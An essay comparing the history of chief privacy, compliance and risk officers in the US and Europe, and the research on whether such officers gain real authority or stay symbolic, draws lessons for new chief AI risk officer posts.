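# What the history of chief privacy officers teaches about chief AI risk officers

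## How privacy, compliance and risk officers became company roles

A chief AI risk officer is a senior manager whose main duty is to limit the harm that an organisation's artificial intelligence (AI) systems might do. Some companies prefer the title "chief responsible AI officer", and an AI developer may have a "head of preparedness". The job is new, but since the 1990s companies, and later government agencies, have appointed similar officers: chief privacy officers to oversee personal data, chief compliance officers to keep the organisation within the law, and chief risk officers to limit a bank's losses. Some of these officers gained real influence over products and spending. Others held symbolic roles, which signal concern to outsiders without changing what the organisation decides. The reasons for this difference matter to anyone now creating an AI risk post.

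Jules Polonetsky was chief privacy officer of the internet advertising company DoubleClick and then of AOL in the early 2000s, and by 2024 he ran the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. In May of that year, while United States government agencies were naming chief AI officers, he told Axios that agencies had to make sure the new officers were "actually empowered", with the tools, staff and authority to build policies into the agency's work and see that people complied. Otherwise, he said, "they can just be for show". In 2000, a trade publication had said much the same about his own appointment.

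### From a German statute to a profession

Accounts differ on who came first, partly because some count a legal duty, some a job title and some a full-time job. Germany was well ahead of the United States in creating a legal duty. The state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, according to *The BDSG as an important legal basis for the data protection officer*, published by the German data protection officers' association (BvD), and a federal act followed in 1977. That act, the *Gesetz zum Schutz vor Mißbrauch personenbezogener Daten bei der Datenverarbeitung* (1977), required a company to appoint a data protection officer if it regularly had at least five employees processing personal data by computer, or twenty processing it by other means, so the duty covered quite small firms as well as large ones. It took effect on 1 July 1977, six months before most of the act,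 and a company that ignored it risked a fine of up to 50,000 marks.

In the United States, the first push was for compliance in general and came from criminal law. New federal guidelines for sentencing organisations convicted of crimes took effect on 1 November 1991. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history published by the US Sentencing Commission, explains their "carrot and stick" design. A judge works out the fine from the seriousness of the offence and the culpability of the company. Four factors raise the culpability score, including obstruction of justice and senior staff's tolerance of the crime. An effective compliance programme lowers it, and so does self-reporting, cooperating or accepting responsibility. In some cases the reduction could reach 95 percent of the fine. For its programme to qualify, a company had to give named people among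 its high-level staff "overall responsibility to oversee compliance", as quoted in LSU Law Center's *Sentencing Guideline Standards for Compliance*. The guidelines did not prescribe a title for these people, but companies soon adopted "chief compliance officer".

Courts have rarely given companies credit for an effective compliance programme. Grilli and colleagues count 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, of which 11 received a lower culpability score for an effective programme. Almost nine in ten had no programme. These figures cover only convicted organisations, most with fewer than 50 employees, so they don't show how many prosecutions good programmes prevented. They do suggest that the guidelines changed companies mostly through anticipation and imitation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission adapted the criteria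 for their own penalties. In the 1996 Caremark case, a Delaware court cited the guidelines in holding that directors have a good-faith duty to see that their company has adequate information and reporting systems. The risk of a personal lawsuit gave directors a reason to want a compliance officer, regardless of how a judge might sentence the company.

The number of compliance officers in the United States rose from 198,000 in 2011 to 291,000 in 2021. These figures are a loose measure of the job's growth because the official category also includes people who check licences, permits and contracts, and they do not show how many were chief officers.

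The title of chief privacy officer also dates from 1991. Acxiom, an Arkansas company that compiles and sells consumer data, gave the role to Jennifer Barrett (later Barrett Glasgow), who had joined in 1974 and worked in almost every part of the business. Publications from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's main association, differ slightly on whether she was the first. IAPP's *A Call for Agility* (2010), a white paper on the profession, calls Acxiom "one of the first organizations on record" to appoint a chief privacy officer. IAPP's *10 in 2010 a chat with Jennifer Barrett* (2010) describes her as "widely considered" the first, and Julie Sartain, in an article for the association, writes that the IAPP recognises her as the first. Nobody appears to have documented an earlier one.

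Barrett told the IAPP that the job took about a quarter of her time at first, and that she spent much of that on improving the direct marketing industry's voluntary rules for telephone and postal advertising. The United States then had no general privacy law for companies such as Acxiom to follow. The idea for the job came from the chief executive, who, as she told Sartain, saw that buying a data company meant having to think about privacy.

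Banks and other financial firms were creating chief risk officers over the same period. James Lam took the title at GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, in 1993, and the book chapter *Organizational responses to risk* reports wide agreement that he was the first to hold it formally. Lam says in Insurance Business' *A risk manager's rise to the C-suite and the boardroom* that he thought of the title himself and put it on his business card. American financial firms led the way in the mid-1990s, according to The CFO's undated article *Rise of the chief risk officer*, which put the number of companies with a board-level risk chief at 200. By the 2020s a vacancy in the post at a large bank was news. Banking Dive noted that Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, though such a vacancy could be either a symptom or a cause of weak risk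 management.

The privacy title spread more widely during the dot-com boom and drew some mockery. Polonetsky told Carson (2012), in *DoubleClick*, that one publication had likened "chief privacy officer" to "chief ninja". DoubleClick placed advertisements across many websites and tracked what people looked at using cookies, small files stored in their browsers. In 1999 it agreed to buy Abacus Direct, which held names, addresses and purchases collected from mail-order catalogues. DoubleClick had promised in its privacy policy not to link the two kinds of data, but it withdrew the promise in a revised policy. In February 2000 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general also took up the matter.

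DoubleClick made its largest privacy decision of the period before its chief privacy officer had started work, and did so under pressure from regulators and business partners. The company first announced that it would create the post as its "point person" on privacy, alongside an advisory board and outside audits, as Internet News' *DoubleClick Takes Initiative on Privacy* reported. *DoubleClick Drops Controversial Plan* (Parker, 2000) reported that on 2 March the chief executive gave up the plan to merge the data until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards. Polonetsky's appointment became public only on 8 March. *DoubleClick Brings Big Names Aboard to Address Privacy Concerns* (Parker, 2000) described the new posts as part of an effort "to deflect privacy concerns". E-Commerce Times ran a blunter headline, *DoubleClick Appoints NYC Commish as Window Dressing*.

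Polonetsky, previously New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, was to report directly to DoubleClick's board of directors. According to Parker, he was to act as a kind of ombudsman for internet users, help DoubleClick's clients adopt privacy policies and police those policies. Webster (2000), in *The Standard*, adds that he was the company's public spokesman on privacy, as a sceptic would expect. But he also hired staff to examine the company's practices. With an audit three or four months away, Elise Berkower, a compliance officer, checked the websites involved in targeted advertising and whether their privacy policies met the requirements. Brooks Dobbs, a technologist, traced how personal information connected to the company's cookies. Three accounting firms carried out five reviews between them. The FTC eventually closed its investigation, having found no breach of the company's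 privacy policy.

Polonetsky told Carson that a scandal lets a privacy chief get policies and people in place quickly, whereas in calm times doing so takes long persuasion. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the team's own recollections a decade later, and nobody in the article names a product that the team blocked.

Legislation then made the job common. In April 2002 the lawyer Anne Wallace, in Alston & Bird's *Anne Wallace Highlights Importance of a Privacy Officer in HR Focus Article* (2002), said that privacy officers had been uncommon a few years earlier and attributed the rise in hiring directly to two American measures. These were the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial firms, and the health privacy regulations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which oblige hospitals and insurers to name a privacy official. In 2003 the Department of Homeland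 Security became the first US agency required by law to appoint a chief privacy officer, according to the IAPP white paper. It chose Nuala O'Connor Kelly, who had worked on Polonetsky's team at DoubleClick. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended the German approach across the European Union by obliging many organisations to appoint a data protection officer.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) dates its founding to 2000, but it took its present form after two associations of privacy officers merged in 2002. Bryant recalls in *Celebrating 20 years* that it had 300 members that December. It had 6,000 by its tenth anniversary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *IAPP*, about 10,000 in 2012 and more than 75,000 twenty years after the merger.

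Those numbers cover the whole occupation, and most people in it were never chiefs. The IAPP white paper found that the earliest privacy chiefs typically had a senior position but little budget and few staff. In the IAPP's 2010 survey, which about 880 of some 6,000 members answered, more than half of respondents ranked below director. A law can also create a post without making it senior. Bojana Bellamy, who then led data privacy compliance at the consultancy Accenture, told the IAPP that European companies had employed privacy staff for ten years but not "at the level of the U.S. based CPO".

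More recent evidence on the seniority of privacy officers is mixed. In Protiviti's *CPO or no?* (2024), Tom Moore, a former chief privacy officer of AT&T, cites a 2023 IAPP survey in which 78 percent of respondents placed their senior privacy leader in the top five levels of the organisation, but only 21 percent in the top two. About 32 percent said this leader reported to the company's chief lawyer, 16 percent to the chief compliance officer and 15 percent to the chief executive, a share that had fallen. Google removed its chief privacy officer post in a 2024 reorganisation.

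Moore reads such cases as a possible loss of standing. Dinstein and Brown, in *Is the 'privacy pro' role dead?*, argue instead that companies are merging privacy into wider jobs covering data and AI, and that these jobs pay 25 to 30 percent more. Both have a stake in the answer, since one is a serving privacy chief and the other works for a recruitment firm that advises on such pay. Companies could also pay more for these jobs while giving privacy less attention, which is the outcome Moore fears.

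### What each officer does in a normal week

The titles sound alike, and in small companies one person may hold several of them. The work differs.

A chief privacy officer works on how the organisation collects, uses and shares personal data. The IAPP survey divided the work into foundations (listing what data the organisation holds, assessing risks, writing policies), processes (training, handling incidents, reporting to management) and strategy, which took about a third of respondents' time and included advising the rest of the organisation. On a given day, the officer might read a contract with a data supplier, then explain to engineers why a new form should not ask for a date of birth. At Acxiom, the privacy team's checks during product development also covered advertising copy, where they looked at "things like tone", as Barrett Glasgow said in IAPP's *A look at the privacy consultants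 of Acxiom* (2013).

A data protection officer does much of the same work as a chief privacy officer, but the law defines the post. Under the German act of 1977, the officer kept a register of the data held and its recipients, supervised the use of the programs that processed it, and trained the staff who handled it. The officer's job is to advise and monitor, so much of it is checking what other people have done. Modern European law adds guarantees of independence.

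A chief compliance officer deals with all the laws that the organisation could break, not only those on personal data. In a given week, the officer may train sales staff on anti-bribery rules, follow up a call to the whistleblowing line, and prepare a report for the board.

The chief risk officer, most often found in a bank, has the only one of the four jobs in which the daily question is usually how much risk to take, rather than whether something is allowed. Traders and lenders take risks on purpose. The risk officer's staff measure those risks (for example, how much the bank would lose if interest rates rose by two points), compare them with limits the board has approved, and press the business to cut back when it gets too close to those limits.

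### A ladder of authority

A job description describes what an officer works on but not what happens when somebody disagrees. An officer may have one of four levels of authority, from weakest to strongest: the right to be informed, to be consulted, to escalate, or to stop a project. The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical product launch, with the same privacy officer at each level in turn.

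The product team at a home thermostat company plans to launch a service that estimates when each customer's house is empty and sells the estimates to home insurers. The privacy officer believes customers never agreed to this when they bought a thermostat, and wants the company to ask each of them first. The product manager expects most to refuse, which would ruin the service.

If the officer has only the right to be informed, they learn about the service in mid-September, perhaps in the same email that goes to customer support. They can correct the privacy notice and draft answers to complaints, but the service starts on 1 October as designed.

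If the team must consult the officer, the officer sees the plan in June, while the design can still change, and recommends asking customers. The product manager must listen but doesn't have to agree, and may offer a compromise, such as a setting that lets customers opt out. The result depends on the manager's goodwill and the quality of the officer's argument. Moore, writing for Protiviti, calls for at least this much involvement when he says a privacy chief needs a stake in how a company changes its products.

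An officer with the right to escalate can take a lost argument to somebody above the product manager, such as the chief executive or a board committee. The preparations continue in the meantime, and the chief executive may well prefer the revenue. Still, the right has an effect before anyone uses it, because a manager who would rather not defend the service to superiors has a reason to settle in June. Polonetsky had this right through his direct line to the DoubleClick board. The German officer of 1977 had it too, and in cases of doubt could also turn to the state supervisory authority, outside the company.

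On the top rung, stop authority, the service cannot start without the officer's approval. Only this rung carries decision authority, the power to settle a matter rather than influence it. If the officer refuses, the service does not launch on the first of October, and the product manager can either add the consent request or ask the chief executive to set aside the refusal. On the rung below, the officer had to appeal to someone more senior to prevent the launch. Few such powers are absolute, since a chief executive can usually overrule or replace an officer, so it matters who may overrule the officer and whether that person has to put the reasons in writing.

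An officer's level of authority need not match the title, and it can vary by matter. The same officer may have a veto over new data suppliers but only get an email about prices. Neither of the founding texts gave the officer the highest level of authority. The German act required the officer to ensure compliance but gave no power to forbid processing, and the American guidelines called for someone to "oversee" compliance.

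### The AI posts

Companies and governments have recently begun to appoint AI officers with similar titles but different purposes. A chief AI officer is in charge of adopting the technology, which means finding work that AI could do, choosing suppliers, training staff and counting the savings. Some also have risk duties. An AI risk officer finds out which AI systems the organisation uses or is building, has them tested, sets conditions on their use and deals with failures. Polonetsky told Axios that he expected chief AI officers in government to do some of both, and described them as responsible for raising issues and mitigating new risks.

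Many AI risk duties have gone to people who already had related jobs. Dinstein and Brown observe that privacy staff had spent years building procedures for assessing risky uses of data, and that companies could extend those procedures to AI. In 2024, the IAPP changed its mission to include "AI governance and digital responsibility".

The thermostat company example shows why a post's purpose matters as much as its rank. If an AI model produced the estimate of empty houses, the chief AI officer would probably sponsor the launch, and the AI risk officer would argue for getting customers' consent. If one person held both jobs, that person would settle the June argument alone, with nobody else to escalate it.

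## Why an officer might gain authority or become a symbol

The thermostat company's privacy officer might have the power to stop the launch, or might only be told about it by email. Researchers in law and sociology have offered four explanations of why officers become powerful or powerless, drawing on the history of American equal opportunity offices, privacy departments and banks. Each explanation is a series of steps, so evidence against any step weakens the whole explanation.

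### The office as proof of compliance

In *Working Law*, Lauren Edelman (2016) studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work, and tried to explain why so much inequality by race and sex remained fifty years later. She argued that the organisations a law regulates end up defining what it means, a process she called legal endogeneity.

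*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) describes how employers' own compliance systems came to influence the way courts applied discrimination law. Congress banned discrimination without defining it or telling judges how to recognise it, so personnel managers and company lawyers had to work out what the law required. Their job was to protect the employer, and they treated the law more as a lawsuit risk than as a duty to make the workplace equal. They wrote policies, set up complaint procedures, ran training and appointed diversity officers, and these measures spread as the professionals learned from one another. Employees then took grievances to the diversity officer and an in-house review team, so the people who had designed the system also decided what the law meant in each case. When employees sued, the company cited the system in its defence. Judges first mentioned such systems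 in passing, later counted them as evidence of compliance, and eventually sometimes accepted their mere existence as enough.

The last step explains why a company might want a powerless officer. If a judge looks only at whether the company has a diversity officer, a powerless one protects the company as well as a powerful one and interferes with fewer decisions.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) tested that step on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Law students read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated the employer's policies, procedures and offices. The study counted a judge as deferring to one of these if he or she took it as a sign of fairness without checking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, the employer's policy told staff to report harassment to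 their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise protection from retaliation. The court recognised these flaws but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the cases. The odds of such a win were about two-thirds lower for each policy or office that a judge deferred to, and 70 percent lower for one that the judge had examined and approved. Deference became more common over time, as Edelman, Krieger and colleagues had already found in *When organizations rule* (2011). In the appeal courts it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 percent of opinions by the mid-1990s.

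Krieger and colleagues could not tell whether these policies and offices persuaded the judges or gave them a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. They doubt the second possibility is the whole explanation, because the link held after they controlled for judges' politics and was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

Edelman's theory would be doubtful if vague laws regularly produced officers who changed decisions, or if courts and regulators regularly checked whether officers had real authority and penalised companies whose officers had none. Such scrutiny does seem able to make a difference. When judges in the sample examined a policy or office and found it inadequate, employees were far more likely to win. Krieger and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that the number of women and minorities in management rose when federal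 contractors agreed to goals and timetables for hiring and promoting them and the government held the contractors to account.

### The expert a company depends on

"New governance" is regulation that sets broad aims and leaves companies to work out the means in dialogue with the regulator. Two other Berkeley professors, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, used the idea to explain why some privacy officers are influential. *New Governance, Chief Privacy Officers, and the Corporate Management of Information Privacy* (2011) draws on interviews with privacy officers at American companies, and *Privacy in Europe* (2013) extends the comparison to Germany, Spain and France through interviews with privacy officers there.

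Their explanation also starts with a vague law. The FTC polices privacy under a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, which gives an engineer almost no guidance on a particular product. The company therefore has to predict what regulators, customers, campaigners and journalists will accept, rather than just fill in a form. Their expectations shift as technology changes, so predicting them takes somebody who talks to regulators, knows privacy officers at other companies and follows the latest scandals. Executives come to rely on this person, bring them into strategy discussions and let them place staff in product teams, so the officer can object while a design can still change.

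In this account, detailed rules have the opposite effect. If a regulator specifies how to register each database, the regulator holds the expertise, and the company needs only a lawyer to follow the instructions, often after the engineers have finished. Bamberger and Mulligan found roughly this pattern. Leading American and German companies had prominent privacy officers with staff throughout the business, while companies in France and Spain mostly treated privacy as a legal formality. They suggested that the stronger departments had arisen "because, rather than in spite, of regulatory ambiguity".

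In both Germany and the United States, companies do much of the interpreting of privacy law themselves. German law is more detailed than American law, which seems to count against the theory, but it still leaves a good deal to interpret. German privacy authorities mostly advise companies and cannot issue binding regulations.

The new governance account would be wrong if companies with open-ended duties gave their officers no more influence than companies with detailed ones, or if influential officers did not change their companies' products. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews provide evidence only about the first possibility. Bamberger and Mulligan call their conclusions tentative, and they did not design the research to measure how well any company protects privacy.

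### Opposite results from the same cause

Edelman's account and Bamberger and Mulligan's both begin with a vague law, but Edelman's ends with a symbolic officer and Bamberger and Mulligan's with an influential one. In both, professionals copy one another's solutions, which spreads empty procedures in Edelman's account and good practice in Bamberger and Mulligan's. Both also use the word "managerialization". For Edelman it means that managers take over a legal right and settle it on the company's terms, while for Bamberger and Mulligan it means that privacy moves out of the legal department and into product design. A vague law alone therefore can't explain how much power an officer has.

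Whether an officer gains authority or becomes a symbol probably depends most on what outsiders check. A judge in a discrimination case looks back at one decision about one employee, and may see little beyond the company's paperwork. A regulator who meets the company before a launch, or a campaign group that tests the product, has a better chance of seeing what the privacy office did. A company can satisfy outsiders with a powerless officer unless they ask what the officer has changed. Bamberger and Mulligan emphasize publicity, and regulators who involve advocates, workers and other companies instead of issuing instructions privately.

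It also matters whether the law rewards procedure. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Supreme Court let employers defend against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. Waldman infers that vague laws are most open to symbolic compliance when they come with rules of this kind. Even an employer that is unsure what equality requires knows which procedures will help it in court.

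Waldman, who did his research inside technology companies, believes that privacy law is going the same way. Douglas's (2022) review of his later book, *Industry unbound*, gives one of Waldman's examples, which is FTC settlements that require a company's encryption to meet "industry standards" that the industry itself sets.

The two accounts could also be true of the same company at different times. An expert is most useful while companies are unsure what regulators want. Once companies have settled on a standard checklist, they can follow it without the expert, so they depend less on the officer, who loses power. On this view, privacy officers would be most powerful in the early years of a new law, and AI risk officers might be most powerful now.

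Douglas raises a difficulty in telling symbolic compliance from real compliance. If real protection requires more than the law as regulators and companies understand it, someone has to say what else it requires, and Douglas finds that Waldman's book largely leaves this open. Asking whether the company did anything differently because of the officer avoids part of this problem, since people who disagree about what privacy requires can still see that a launch was cancelled or a product redesigned.

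### The officer's own agenda

Edelman's theory and the new governance account mostly explain officers by what companies need from them, but officers also have their own ambitions and habits of thought. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin, earlier research found that compliance professionals exaggerate the likelihood of government penalties, which enlarges their own role. Such an officer pushes the company to do more than the law demands.

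Dobbin argued that bank risk officers served their ambitions in a different way. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), which he wrote with the sociologist Kim Pernell as lead author, tries to explain why American banks bought more new and complex derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or the chance that a borrower defaults. Pernell writes in a University of Toronto article that risk managers gained influence in banks during the crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s. To regain it, they stopped presenting themselves as people who limited losses and began to promise higher "risk-adjusted returns", or more profit per unit of risk. When new regulations in the early 2000s led banks to promote these managers to chief risk officer, the managers already saw derivatives as the right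 tools for the job.

The new chief risk officers had seniority and influence with the chief executive, but used them to encourage what regulators had hoped they would restrain. An officer can therefore gain a great deal of authority without making the organisation safer.

The theory would lose support if officers with different training and rewards all behaved alike. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank risk officers, instead found that they interpreted the role of "business partner" differently. Some wanted to advise on major decisions, while others wanted to build risk measures into the way the bank judged performance. Canada is a harder case for the theory, because many Canadian banks had also appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Pernell does not know whether the Canadian officers had a different professional agenda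 or whether chief executives and investors restrained them. The second explanation would mean that an officer's agenda does damage mainly where nobody more powerful checks it.

### Licence to take risks

Psychologists call it "moral licensing" when people who have done something good feel freer to do something less good afterwards. Dobbin and Pernell's study extends the idea to companies. A bank appoints a chief risk officer, trading desk managers take this as a sign that the bank's risks are under control, and they police their own behaviour less. Total risk can then rise even if the officer is careful and competent.

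The same thing could happen at the thermostat company. Before there was a privacy officer, the product manager might have asked a few colleagues whether customers would object to the sale of the estimates. Now the manager assumes the officer will catch any problem. If the officer has only the right to be informed, nobody checks the plan until September. Customers could therefore be worse off with a symbolic officer than with none.

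Licensing and the officer's own agenda both predict that banks with chief risk officers will take more risk, so a rise in risk alone cannot distinguish between them. If licensing is the cause, managers should relax as soon as the bank announces the appointment, including in areas the officer never reviews. If the officer's agenda is the cause, the increase should come later and be largest in the products the officer recommends. Licensing would be in doubt if managers' own checks stayed as strict as before. However, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) found in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that banks with stronger risk controls took less risk. Managers at those banks may still have relaxed, but if so, the risk departments more than made up for it.

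### Seven conditions to test

Together, the four explanations suggest seven conditions that could determine whether an officer gains authority and whether the officer uses it to reduce harm.

1. *Legal mandate.* Some laws only require that the post exist, while others define its duties and powers. Edelman's theory implies that the first kind will produce many officers and little change.
2. *Reporting line.* This is the person or body that can hire, pay and dismiss the officer. Bamberger and Mulligan associate influence with access to top executives, although the bank risk officers had that too.
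3. *Stop authority.* How often an officer refuses a project matters as well as the power to do so. One who never refuses may work with unusually careful teams, or may have a veto only on paper.
4. *Protection from dismissal.* An officer who expects to lose the job after an unwelcome refusal has a reason not to refuse.
5. *Staff in business units.* These are the people who would tell the officer about the new service in June. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees thought them essential in large, decentralised companies. Their presence may also make it harder for managers to believe that somebody elsewhere is dealing with the risk.
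6. *Outside pressure.* Regulators, courts, investors, campaigners and the press can all supply it. The comparison between Edelman's theory and new governance suggests that it helps only when they look at what the officer has done, since pressure merely to have an officer is easy to satisfy.
7. *The officer's own incentives.* These include pay, training, professional reputation and hopes for the next job. A bonus tied to sales of the thermostat service would give the officer a reason to approve it, and so would a profession that mostly admires people who find ways to say yes.

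## What leading privacy officers told interviewers in five countries

In 1994 the management scholar H. Jeff Smith published a study of how seven American companies handled personal data, which Bamberger and Mulligan describe as the only sustained research on the subject before their own. Smith found nobody resembling an influential privacy officer. The companies had no privacy policy in several important areas, and they failed to follow the policies they did have. Senior executives did not treat privacy as a strategic matter and left it to mid-level managers without special expertise, who dealt with problems as they came up. One of these managers told Smith that top executives rarely asked about the privacy implications of a new use of data, and added, "we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something".

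Smith blamed the ambiguity of American law for companies' inaction on privacy. They assumed that protecting privacy would get in the way of business, and without clear rules, they did nothing until someone outside forced them to act. He proposed a European-style remedy with common principles, codes of practice for each industry, and a government board to hear complaints and help companies write the codes.

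Congress did not pass such a law. Nearly twenty years later, the United States still had separate privacy statutes for different industries and no dedicated privacy regulator. Yet many companies now had a chief privacy officer, and some had hundreds of privacy staff. Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know why companies had changed without a change in the statutes.

### How the researchers chose and questioned the officers

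Bamberger and Mulligan asked academics, practising lawyers, regulators, campaigners, consultants, trade groups and journalists to name leaders in the privacy field, then approached the officers whose companies others looked to as models. In the United States this led them to the privacy heads of nine companies, according to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*. Most of the people they interviewed worked for large companies, but only some were in industries with their own privacy statute. They included lawyers and people who had worked in technology, operations or government.

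The researchers conducted their first interview with each person between 2008 and 2012, with the European interviews starting in 2010. These first interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes and were usually face to face. The researchers used questionnaires to collect details of each officer's career and company, and followed up later to fill gaps and check that the information was still accurate. They read organisation charts, process documents and training materials, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies. They also interviewed regulators and outside lawyers.

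Bamberger and Mulligan published their American results in two articles in 2011. *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* contrasted written law with company practice, and the companion article concentrated on the officers. Their 2013 article added Germany, Spain and France, and their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom. They told the law professor Daniel Solove, who interviewed them about the book, that they had conducted more than 100 interviews in all.

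### Rank, deference and trained staff in American companies

The American officers belonged to senior management, often to its top tier. They could raise privacy issues with the board, and they took part in decisions about company strategy.

Much of the officers' freedom came from their superiors' uncertainty about what customers expected. One officer recalled that the bosses asked for a "wonderful privacy program" and said "you tell us what that means". An executive in that position has no checklist for judging the officer's answer.

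The officers treated the statutes as a minimum. "The law in privacy will only get you so far", one said. A company whose devices constantly exchange data about their users may have told its customers about this and met every legal duty, yet the exchanges could still reveal a customer's location or need for a particular medical treatment. The officers therefore tried to work out what customers would expect, and every one mentioned this when explaining what privacy meant to the company. To keep up with these expectations, they spent about half their working time with outsiders, including government officials, campaigners and privacy officers at other companies.

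Inside their companies, the officers relied on small central teams and many trained people elsewhere. One officer had 20 staff who worked only on privacy and directed 300 more who handled it within their own business units. Another company had 30 to 40 full-time privacy employees and 400 part-time ones, and a third had about 18 full-time privacy managers, not counting lawyers. The more junior people in the units spotted problems and passed them on, while senior ones worked with the central office to write their unit's policies. In some companies these people reported to the chief privacy officer, and in others to an executive in their own part of the business.

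A privacy officer who learns of a plan early can still lose the argument over it. One officer described the central team's job as "enabling the compliance of the business" and held business executives responsible for the results. If the officer heard bad news about a unit, the officer sent in the auditors. This method works only if a bad audit has consequences for the unit's executives, and the audit can come too late to stop a launch.

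### The Federal Trade Commission and other sources of influence

Bamberger and Mulligan trace much of the officers' standing to the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC had long enforced a few specific privacy statutes, but it did not begin to apply its general power over "unfair or deceptive" practices to personal information until 1995. It started with public workshops, where campaigners, companies and academics argued about new uses of data in front of journalists and congressional staff. The workshops built a public record of which practices people objected to and why. The FTC also surveyed websites, published guidance and pressed industries to write codes of conduct.

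The FTC later began to act against practices it considered unfair, even where a company had disclosed something about them to customers. It also took up complaints from campaign groups, as it had in the DoubleClick case. A lawyer could no longer protect the company just by drafting a careful privacy notice. One officer described the FTC's expectations as an "extra layer" beyond strict compliance that no privacy officer wanted to test.

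State laws on data breaches added to the pressure. By the time of the research, 45 states required companies to tell people when a security failure had exposed their information. Lapses that companies could once have kept quiet became news, and often led to investigations and settlements. Other companies learned from the settlement terms what regulators expected, and the publicity brought the subject to boards' attention.

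Officers also gained influence from their profession, which gave them knowledge at little cost. One said that a request for half a million dollars to research opt-in consent would get nowhere, but that colleagues at companies with excellent programmes were willing to share what they had learned. Another explained that protecting personal information was worth more to a whole industry than to any single company, so companies had little reason to keep their methods secret. An officer who could point to what Microsoft did also had a better argument with superiors.

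These changes happened in roughly the same years, so the interviews can't separate their effects. Still, judging by the comparison with Smith's study, vague law probably gives officers influence only when someone outside the company can hold it to account for guessing wrong about privacy. American law was vague in both 1994 and 2008, but by 2008 a company that guessed wrong was much more likely to face a regulator, a reporter or a campaign group.

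### Germany's old post and new power

German law has required companies to appoint privacy officers since 1977, but the officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed there said the requirement alone had not made them powerful. Many companies had met it grudgingly by hiring an outside lawyer, and one officer estimated that more than half had nobody in the post. Regulators seldom enforced the requirement. The officers said they had gained their full authority only recently, after companies had to disclose breaches and a series of scandals had linked privacy to corporate reputation. Officers whose own companies had been through a scandal were especially likely to report more power and resources.

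The German interviewees ranked from vice president to senior executive, and all dealt regularly with the board. One personally gave an hour of training to each board member and other top managers, about 70 people worldwide. An officer who had reported to the finance chief said the post had much more impact once the company made one board member responsible for privacy, legal affairs and compliance.

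Staff in the business units were as important to most of the German officers as to the Americans. Between 4 and 17 people reported directly to each officer, and as many as 300 others elsewhere in the company had privacy training and duties. One officer, working alone at headquarters, had written fifteen policies and guidelines in a day. They had "absolutely no effect" because nobody was there to help put them into practice.

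Formally, these officers only gave advice. One acknowledged that managers were "relatively free to decide also against our recommendations". Some found ways to make their advice harder to refuse. One officer whose managers would not listen took them along to the data protection authority so that they would hear the same thing there. Officers also showed new products to the authorities before launch. One advised, "Never go to an authority with a question, always go with a solution", and another met the lead authority every six weeks to two months.

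One German officer had something close to the authority to stop software projects. The company already required anyone who wanted to develop software to apply for funding, and the privacy office added its own check to that process: "you get your money only if you get our approval". The officer thought it almost impossible for a privacy office to create such a checkpoint by itself. This suggests that a new officer may gain more from joining an approval process that people already follow than from setting up a separate one.

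Works councils, which represent employees inside German companies, gave privacy officers a powerful ally. A council must approve how the company processes employees' data, and it can block a system. The councils also gave officers a reason to discuss fairness and trust, not only legal compliance. The law did not require one company to protect data from outside Europe to the European standard, and its board members disagreed over whether to do so. The chief executive asked how the company could justify treating a customer in Nigeria with less respect than one in Austria.

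### Spain, France and the United Kingdom

Spain's data protection agency enforced detailed rules with heavy fines, and privacy officers there spent much of their time trying to avoid fines. Most were lawyers, and many worked on privacy only part-time. They had less senior titles, smaller staffs and less contact with the board than the Germans and Americans. Several thought full compliance was impossible. One company measured its compliance at 82 percent and accepted the rest as a risk. Another officer said that businesses with ten million customers treated fines "like a tax" because they were bound to make mistakes with so many customers. Managers could go ahead with a product even if a Spanish officer objected, because "it's a business decision".

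The Spanish interviews also suggest that detailed rules can discourage thought. One interviewee said that German customers discussed security measures at length, although their law covered security in about ten bullet points. Spanish customers, whose rules were much longer, typically wanted only a promise to comply. Another officer said that business managers considered the privacy problems of cloud computing solved once they heard that the data centre would be in Europe, even though engineers in India, Egypt and Chile could still access the data.

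There were exceptions. Officers at Spanish technology companies were trying to get involved early in product development, and two of them attributed their companies' wider view of privacy partly to American connections. Both also had strong support from their companies' leaders. At companies with many individual customers, the risk of publicity had led officers to build closer relations with the regulator.

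In France the data protection authority, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), settled most questions of interpretation itself. Its instructions could be so detailed that they listed a customer's first name, last name and gender as separate items that a company might store. Few of the French officers had more than one or two people working full-time on privacy, and more than half worked on it only part-time themselves, some for as little as 15 percent of their time. Over a third of the companies had either appointed a single officer for the whole firm very recently or not yet done so. A longer-serving officer remembered starting out "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss.

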